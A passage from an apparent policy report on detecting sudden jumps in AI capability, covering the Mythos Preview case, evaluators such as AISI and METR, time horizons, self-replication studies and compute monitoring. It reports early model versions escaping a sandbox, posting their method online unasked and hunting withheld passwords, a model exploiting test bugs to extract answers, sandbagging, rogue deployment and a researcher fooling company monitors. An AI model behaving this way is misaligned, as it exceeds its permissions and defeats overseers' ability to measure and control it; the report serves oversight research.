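On February 27, three days after internal use of the model began, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic because of limits the company placed on military use. Anthropic still briefed officials about the model during the dispute, but it did so by choice, and another company in the same position might not have.

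Washington took stronger action in June, imposing export controls on the successor models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to them. Techdirt's *mythos*, an archive of opinionated reporting, traces the government's decision to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had reported to officials. The warning therefore came from outside the developer, from one of Anthropic's largest investors.

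### How large the leap was

The comparison with Opus 4.6 shows a leap in some fields and ordinary progress in others. In the table, the mathematics and command-line scores come from Digital Watch's summary of Anthropic's benchmarks, the Firefox counts from *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026), and the other figures from the system card.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
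| Flaws in the Firefox browser: working attacks built | 2 | 181 |
| CyberGym: known flaws in real software reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| USAMO 2026: mathematical olympiad problems | 42.3% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: system administration | 65.4% | 82.0% |
| Virus protocol trial: critical errors out of 18 (fewer is better) | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Long virology tasks: scores on the two tasks | 0.79, 0.91 | 0.81, 0.94 |

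The Firefox result has the widest gap. Opus 4.6 had produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made the task into a standard test, in which a model receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and must use one of them to build an attack that copies a secret file. Mythos Preview succeeded far more often than Opus 4.6, but nearly all its successes relied on the same two flaws. When testers removed those two, it still did much better than the older models. In all, it could use four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so a success in it does not amount to a successful attack on a real user.

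The model improved only modestly in biology. The experts gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time, and none gave it a 4. An alert based on biology alone would have shown little unusual in the spring of 2026.

Some outsiders doubted that the advance in cybersecurity was so large. Schneier and Lie pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. They also objected that Anthropic had not published how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Outside contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89 percent of 198 cases, but those cases were selected reports, not the model's raw output.

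Aisle's result is less damaging than it may look, because a flaw is much easier to find once a published example has shown that it exists and roughly what kind it is. The Firefox and CyberGym comparisons avoid this problem because both models start with the same information. But they do not include Aisle's smaller models, so they cannot show that the ability was unique to Mythos Preview. If cheap models could already find such flaws with good tools and guidance, part of the danger was a latent capability that existed before February, and the detection delay was longer than Anthropic's dates imply.

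### What the tests miss

Poor elicitation can hide an ability. In one of Anthropic's research tests, a model must make a demanding piece of code run faster. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster, just short of the 200 that Anthropic equates with eight hours of expert work. With an experimental scaffold, it made the code 427 times faster, past the 300 that Anthropic equates with 40 hours. Mythos Preview reached 399 with the standard scaffold, so on this task, changing the scaffold raised the speedup more than switching to the newer model did.

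Simple mistakes can have the same effect. While testing Mythos Preview, the company discovered a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could hold in memory. It reran the tests on Opus 4.6 and concluded that its earlier judgements still held. But it conceded that oversights found late in the process had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

To measure how well elicitation works, researchers need a model whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the skills without the password. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored the skills fully, and could also unlock other skills that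 the demonstrations did not cover. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without showing the model any, also often worked.

These findings are encouraging for abilities that testers know how to look for, but neither method helps much with an ability nobody has thought of. Demonstrations require someone who can already do the task, and reinforcement learning requires a way to grade the answers. The researchers also hid the skills through ordinary training, which may be easier to reverse than whatever hides a skill in a model when nobody has hidden it deliberately.

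Even careful tests can underestimate a model because testers have limited time and computing power. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) described its results as "a lower bound" on the model's potential abilities, because better prompts, longer runs or further training might bring out more. Outside testers of Mythos Preview found that its performance in simulated network attacks was still rising when it reached their limit on how much text it could process. A company that bases an alert threshold on such results needs a buffer for abilities its testers may have missed, as well as for future progress.

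A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than usual or deliberately do badly (sandbagging). In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour, but it has an opportunity to sandbag.

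A model may recognize that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic therefore looked for signs of test recognition in Mythos Preview's internal activity as well as its written reasoning, and tried suppressing them. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* still lists this problem as a limitation of the company's safety argument, along with the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

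Some dangerous behaviour appears only in long, realistic jobs. The 24-hour review had cleared Mythos Preview for internal use, but Anthropic later admitted that it had not understood the risk from early versions of the model when it deployed them. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sandbox, a computer sealed off from the wider network, and to message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model also described its method on several public but obscure websites, which nobody had told it to do. In other cases, early versions searched a computer's memory for passwords that staff had deliberately withheld.

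Anthropic's automated audits had struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where most of this behaviour happened. Monitoring also found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from the company's coding tool, so a normal set of tests would almost certainly have missed them. Heavy internal use gave Anthropic some of the volume that normally comes with public release, and so a better chance of seeing rare behaviour, but by then the model was already working on the company's own systems.

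Tests also become less informative as models improve. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the hacking challenges that Anthropic used from a benchmark called Cybench, in all ten attempts at each. It also exceeded top human performance on the automated research tasks that the company had used to show that a model was not yet dangerous. Failing those tasks would have been reassuring, but passing them did not prove that the model was dangerous, so they no longer gave the company useful evidence. Bova and colleagues modelled this fall in sensitivity at the top of the scale. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated by August, and the company was less confident in its conclusion that the risk was low.

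A jump also weakens evidence from earlier models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) argued partly that because previous models had shown no dangerous hidden goals, a similar successor probably had none. Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the gap in capability between it and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gap between earlier releases.

### A threshold that changed its wording

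When test results are hard to interpret, whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how the company worded it. One of Anthropic's thresholds covered AI that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make new biological or chemical weapons far deadlier than any before. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that Mythos Preview and many other models already did this on "a very literal reading", because they made such teams more productive in general. The company argued that it had a different danger in mind and that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold in the sense it intended.

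It changed the text on May 26, seven weeks after the admission. The new threshold applies if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, as the team would otherwise have needed to do. The baseline is what a team could do with the best AI of 2023.

The new wording is clearer, and a threshold that any good research assistant would cross is useless as an alarm. The order of events is still awkward, because the company decided the old wording was wrong only after finding that its models met it. The company also made both judgements itself. An outsider reading only the policy can't tell whether the threshold stayed the same or rose. A firmer safeguard would be to have outside experts apply both wordings to the same test results before any change takes effect.

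### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

If AI made AI research much faster, dangerous abilities of every kind could arrive earlier than forecast, so the main warning sign is the pace of progress itself. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if the rate of progress doubles, the doubling plausibly results largely from automation, and continuing the trend would lead to still more acceleration. Under the policy's definition, doubling a baseline of ninefold annual growth in effective compute means achieving two years of growth in one, which is an 81-fold increase. Anthropic has also suggested adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger lighter precautions.

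In April 2026 the company tried to measure how fast capabilities were improving, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted two lines to the scores, much as Ho and colleagues had, and tried placing the break at each of three previous models. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which model marked the break. Few benchmarks were hard enough to determine Mythos Preview's score precisely.

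Anthropic accepted that progress had accelerated but denied that AI was the main reason. It had interviewed the people responsible for the key advances and found that AI had not helped them much. This is the most direct evidence for its conclusion, but the company said it was also the hardest to share, because the details would reveal sensitive research. The measurement also lags. A model's score reflects the tools that helped to build it, so any acceleration due to Mythos Preview would show up only in its successors' scores.

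Staff surveys give earlier but weaker evidence. On average, technical employees felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of research, because research also needs scarce computing power for large experiments. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times greater. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply that a fourfold gain speeds up research by about 30 percent. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold.

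Anthropic also had false alarms. In the first weeks of internal use, employees reported several major research contributions that they believed the model had made independently. When Anthropic investigated, it found that each contribution was real but was smaller than it had seemed or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. The company noted that it had followed up only positive claims, so it might have missed contributions that nobody reported.

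Even before Mythos Preview, METR judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. By August, AI was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software. The company believed this had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

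The overall pace of progress can stay steady while AI's contribution grows, for example if new ideas are getting harder to find and AI compensates. Anthropic considered this case in July 2026 and decided that it would not cross the threshold, since the trend might continue at the same rate. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to mark the start of runaway progress, but it makes the threshold less useful as a warning sign, because the pace could rise quickly if whatever was holding it back disappeared.

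## Tests by independent evaluators

Anthropic itself decided whether Mythos Preview had crossed the company's thresholds. An independent evaluator has no product to launch and less reason to explain away a bad result. But what it can detect, and how early, depends on the access the developer gives it.

### Who tests, and on what terms

Two of the main evaluators are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. In late 2024 the two institutions tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. The non-profit SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

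METR, also a non-profit, studies how much AI agents can do without help. It has worked with five large developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) and has investigated incidents, including the Hugging Face intrusion. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it free access to models.

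The same page lists 15 METR evaluation reports since March 2023, and developers took part in 12 of them. The other three cover Chinese models whose parameters anyone can download. METR published its report on DeepSeek-R1 on March 5, 2025, 44 days after the model's release, and its report on DeepSeek-V3 48 days after that model's release. An evaluator can therefore test an open model without its developer's cooperation, but it gets the model on the same day as everyone else, including people who want to misuse it.

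Even when a developer cooperates, the evaluator may have little time. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had recently given some testers only days, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

A few days is too short even for a routine measurement, which takes at least one to two weeks according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's staff first set up access to the model and try different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, fix whatever breaks, and have several people check suspicious successes.

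The developer may also be able to restrict what the evaluator publishes. For its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about its internal practices. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR understood informally that the reviewers would check only for confidential material, and it says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had worked under similar terms in November 2025, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

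METR publishes time horizons, its main measure of ability, only for models that are public and only once it is confident in the estimate. If it measured a jump in a model that the developer then kept for internal use, this policy would not require METR to tell anyone.

### The UK institute's tests of Mythos Preview

AISI described its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One of the two kinds of test it used was capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level exercises. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 percent of the time.

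Those exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines many. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

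The completed attacks, which attracted attention, are weaker evidence of a jump than they look. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had been equally likely to finish, and three of their twenty attempts had succeeded, Mythos Preview would have had all three successes about one time in ten. The average number of steps completed uses more of the data and also shows progress in models that never finish. A smooth measure like this could have given earlier notice.

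Ten attempts may also be too few to reveal an ability. A model that finishes the task in 5 percent of attempts has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten, but an attacker could keep trying.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no defenders or security software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

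The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that AISI had early access to the model but gives no date. AISI's own account gives neither the date its access began nor the date the model first completed the attack, so readers cannot use it to calculate the delay between the two. AISI published in April, after Anthropic's announcement on the 7th, so the public got an independent result between 42 and 65 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model.

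The British government may have learned of the result much sooner than other governments, because AISI is part of it. Yet British financial regulators began their urgent talks only after the public announcement. Either the news had not spread far within the government or confidentiality had prevented those who knew from sharing it.

AISI can recognise a jump more easily than a newcomer because it has years of comparable results. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking ability, measured by the length of the tasks models could do, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. That raises the implied annual growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend by a wide margin. AISI did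 not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend, the same uncertainty that Epoch AI's index left about Fable 5.2.

On May 13, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The difference between six and three could easily be luck, but no model had previously finished Cooling Tower. An evaluator's finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability may therefore go out of date within weeks, even if the model keeps its name. AISI had already concluded that undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and it plans to build simulations with active defenders.

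### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure expresses an AI model's ability as a length of time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to carry out a set of tasks, and for most tasks it takes an average of the successful times (the geometric mean). The AI model then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

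P(success) = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)),

where *t* is the time a human expert needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the benchmark formula earlier. The value *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. When a task takes a human exactly that long, the model has an even chance of completing it.

The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. The AI usually works for much less time. A model succeeds about half the time on tasks at its horizon, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

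METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its public chart on May 8, 2026, a month after the announcement. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives the estimate as 17.4 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55.1 hours. Also on May 8, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take a human that long, The Decoder reported.

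Mythos Preview's estimated horizon of 17.4 hours was almost exactly on trend, so it would not have been cause for alarm by itself. Opus 4.6, released about two months earlier, had a horizon of 12.0 hours. On METR's current fit, horizons double about every 129 days, so an increase from 12.0 to 17.4 hours would take 69 days.

The less quoted 80 percent horizon, however, the length of task at which the model succeeds four times out of five, rose from 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 to 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. At the same doubling rate, that increase would have taken six months, but it took about two. The confidence intervals overlap (27 to 170 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 1.6 to 6.7 hours for Mythos Preview), so this evidence is only suggestive. But METR has many more tasks in this range, so the 80 percent figure may have been the better warning.

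### When a measure runs out of tasks

METR's suite was close to saturated because it had so few long tasks. Suppose its five longest tasks each took a human 20 hours. If success rates fell with task length as steeply as they did for Mythos Preview, a model with a 40-hour horizon would be expected to solve about three of the five, and a model with a 160-hour horizon about four. A fourfold jump, equal to more than eight months of progress at the current rate, would therefore show up as one extra solved task, a difference that luck could easily produce or hide.

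Evaluators also can no longer use a saturated measure to tell an ordinary advance from a dangerous one, because every strong new model gets the same result, "at least 16 hours". Decision makers might come to ignore that result.

Cotra (2026) described the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, before Mythos Preview came out. In January 2026, when the leading model's horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than roughly 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, took this as a sign that the forecast had been much too low, but noted that it had become very hard to tell levels of ability apart in that range.

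Cheating makes the readings worse. While METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
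|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. That was reasonable for an ordinary release, but it would be a poor way to detect a jump, because an evaluator who relies on the trend when the test fails will tend to conclude that nothing unusual has happened.

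METR's measure works again for now because a new suite with much longer tasks has extended its range. Kinniment and colleagues published results from the suite on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because paying experts to spend weeks on each task is slow and expensive. Errors in those estimates could produce a false jump in the results or hide a real one.

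The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time humans need. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take about two. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modest improvement within the easier range would look like a large jump and could cause a false alarm.

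A time horizon in software is also weak evidence about other kinds of work. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. The new suite includes some tasks that need judgement, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

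Faisal also describes how the author and investor Ramez Naam analyzed internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. For work that the companies' employees gave to AI, Naam estimated the 80 percent horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer.

This gap matters more for some dangers than for others. METR's tasks are fairly similar to breaking into a computer, which has a clear test of success. They are less similar to running a research programme or a long deception, which have no such test, so the chart could cause alarm about those dangers too early.

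### A result that experts expected years later

An evaluator can also find that an ability has arrived long before specialists expected it. In 2025, Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of 322 questions, many with images, about problems in virology laboratories. The questions cover practical knowledge that is hard to look up. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and outscored 94 percent of the experts on those matched questions.

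The Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain abilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test, which most of the experts did not expect until after 2030. Later work with SecureBio suggested that o3, released in April 2025, had already done so.

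The experts had said in advance that this ability would make an epidemic about five times as likely, but it arrived at least five years earlier than they predicted. Without the test, they might have continued to think it was years away. This is the best argument for building hard tests early, as Bova and colleagues recommend, because the ability was recognized quickly once the test existed.

The test measures answers to questions, though, and someone who gets good answers must still do the laboratory work. Developers' trials with human participants test the danger more directly, but the Mythos Preview tests showed that these trials are too slow to repeat for every version of a model.

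### The dispute over self-replication

Evaluators can disagree even about whether an ability exists. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two openly available models could copy themselves. They gave each model a scaffold with tools and told it to replicate. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate, running copy of itself in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in nine of ten. In a 2025 follow-up, they reported success with 11 of 32 AI systems.

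Shanghai AI Laboratory reached a less alarming conclusion about models of roughly the same generation. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) put most of the models it tested in its lowest risk zone for self-replication and a few reasoning models in the middle zone, with none crossing its red line.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as self-replication. The Fudan researchers drew the red line at a model making a live copy of itself without human help. This mostly takes ordinary system administration if the machine already holds the model's files. Surviving in the outside world is much harder. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) divides the problem into obtaining the model's parameters, obtaining money and computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running. AISI found that models could do many of the components but judged that none yet posed a credible threat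 of replicating by itself. The models struggled, for example, with the identity checks that some cloud providers require.

Both positions can therefore be true, but they lead to opposite actions. A minister who read only the Fudan paper would think AI had already crossed the line, while one who read only the Shanghai laboratory's report would think there was still time. The Fudan result is better understood as a first signal about one component than as a false alarm. Evaluators could agree, before testing a model, on which steps it must complete without help to cross the line, so that decision makers don't mistake a disagreement over definitions for one about facts.

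### Testing unreleased models

Most of these tests happened close to a model's release or after it. But in early 2026, for its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. This is the best test so far of whether outsiders can detect a jump before the public does.

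METR examined the period from February 16 to March 16, which included the first three weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use. According to Metavert, METR put the 50 percent horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and judged that internal models probably reached 16 hours or more. The 80 percent horizons were about an hour and a half for the public models and three to four hours for the internal ones. At the usual doubling rate, that puts the internal models four to six months ahead.

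METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The evidence included results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. One METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. Monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they could read the reasoning of a model that reasons in words.

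METR did not publish any of this until May 19, 64 days after the period ended and six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Reviews of company documents are slow too. When METR (2026) published its criticism of Anthropic's February Risk Report on May 8, the company had already been using Mythos Preview internally for more than two months.

| Independent evidence | Date published | Days since internal use of Mythos Preview began |
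|---|---|---|
| AISI's first hacking results | April 2026 | 42–65 |
| METR's time horizon | May 8 | 73 |
| AISI's tests of a newer version | May 13 | 78 |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | May 19 | 84 |

These are the dates when the public found out. The evaluators knew earlier and could have told the developer, and in AISI's case part of a government, well before publication.

METR ran a second exercise between August and October. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of the company. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

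Even with this much access, METR could not determine why Anthropic's progress had sped up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. METR published its findings in November 2026, about 13 months after the change began. Some of that delay was unavoidable because it takes several models to establish a new trend, but an evaluator with continuous access could have started tracking the change much sooner.

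The two exercises began about six months apart. If METR kept to that interval and had a 40 percent chance of catching a jump each time, it would take a year on average to catch one, not counting time for writing and redaction. Taking part is also voluntary, and a company with something alarming to hide would have the strongest reason to stay out.

Independent evaluators are useful more for their judgement than for their speed. They recognised weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning about automated research that the company had missed, and they compared several developers on the same terms. The easiest improvement would be to issue a warning before the full report. An evaluator could tell a named official on the day it found a dangerous ability, in a few sentences that revealed no technical secrets, and argue with the company about redactions to the report afterwards.

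## Computing power and data centres as warning signs

When a developer keeps a model to itself, evaluators can't test it, but outsiders can still watch the chips, buildings and electricity needed to build it. Researchers call computing power "compute" and measure the size of a training run by the number of calculations, or operations, it takes.

Evidence about computing power can arrive before the first of the five dates, because somebody has to build and equip a data centre before anyone can train a model in it. But it is never direct evidence of the dangerous capability.

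### What outsiders can observe

Chip sales are the easiest to follow. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates them from company accounts, analysts' coverage and press reports. Epoch AI also uses customs data to work out which countries the chips go to. Counting chips is not enough, because newer chips are more powerful. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

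Large data centres are also hard to miss. Satellite images show land clearing, new roofs and cooling equipment, and local permits often list the backup generators. At Colossus 2, a site in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, land clearing began on February 28, 2025, and the first cluster of chips came online around October 19, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. An observer therefore had more than seven months' notice that a very large computer was being built.

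It is harder to find out who uses the machines, because many deals to use another company's chips stay secret. SpaceXAI also owns the chips at a neighbouring site, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of that site's capacity.

Developers could also declare their training runs. That would be the most direct evidence, but it depends on the developer's honesty and usually on a law requiring disclosure.

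### From a satellite image to a training run

Colossus 2 is a good example because its owner later published figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI starts with cooling, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. It fitted a formula that predicts a cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans. An image from September 8, 2025 showed 121 chillers, which Epoch AI estimated could support 200 megawatts.

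With 200 megawatts, the site could run about 96,000 chips. Nvidia rates the GB200 processors there at up to 1,200 watts each. Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server, the network and other computing equipment, which gives about 2,090 watts per chip. Each chip can do at most 5·10¹⁵ operations a second at the 8-bit precision common in training, so together they can do at most about 4.8·10²⁰.

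The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for the last step:

*C* = *N* · *L* · *H* · *U*,

where *C* is the training compute, *N* the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* the peak speed of one chip, and *U* the share of that speed the run achieves. If all 96,000 chips worked for 90 days at 30 percent of their peak (both figures are assumptions), they would perform about 1.1·10²⁷ operations.

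The chip count estimated from the image was close, at 13 percent too low. The company later said in a filing for its share offering that the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors. Other sites may be harder to estimate. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time, and that uncertainty alone gives a range of 0.8·10²⁷ to 1.6·10²⁷ operations for the training run.

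That twofold range is small compared with the uncertainty about how the owner uses the site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that one data centre does not necessarily correspond to one training run. Training for a month on a quarter of the chips would use about 9·10²⁵ operations, while training for six months on all of them would use 2.2·10²⁷, 24 times as many.

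A site's computing capacity also depends on the type of chip it uses. In Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the first and third buildings each have 79 megawatts of computing equipment, but the first added the equivalent of 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 and the third added the equivalent of 111,000 in 2026. Chips also differ between countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts, or 18 percent of Colossus 2's current power, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the site's computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI often has to infer the type of chip from who owns the site and when it opened.

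Some errors are much larger, as when Epoch AI once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered about 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

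Epoch AI says that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. On the assumptions above, a 100-megawatt site full of GB200s could do 5·10²⁶ operations in about 80 days. That would match the training run for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI has listed as the largest known. A developer could therefore repeat a run of that size at a site that nobody had listed.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines tell developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, so the notice can be due before there is a model to test. The notice must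 give the number of operations and explain the estimate, which can be off by up to 30 percent.

At the rate assumed above, the first part of Colossus 2 would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 19 hours. If its owner made the estimate one day and started training the next, the training run could pass the threshold about 12 days before the two-week deadline for giving notice.

A bigger weakness is that the threshold no longer singles out unusual models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Grok 4 exceeded it by a factor of fifty. If nearly every serious new model triggers a notice, a notice barely changes the probability that a given model has made a sudden jump in capability.

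The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to its *General FAQ*. Since August 2, 2026, it can enforce all these duties with fines. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that models a company never sells may also be covered. The FAQ includes models used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. It is less clear whether models used only for research are covered, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

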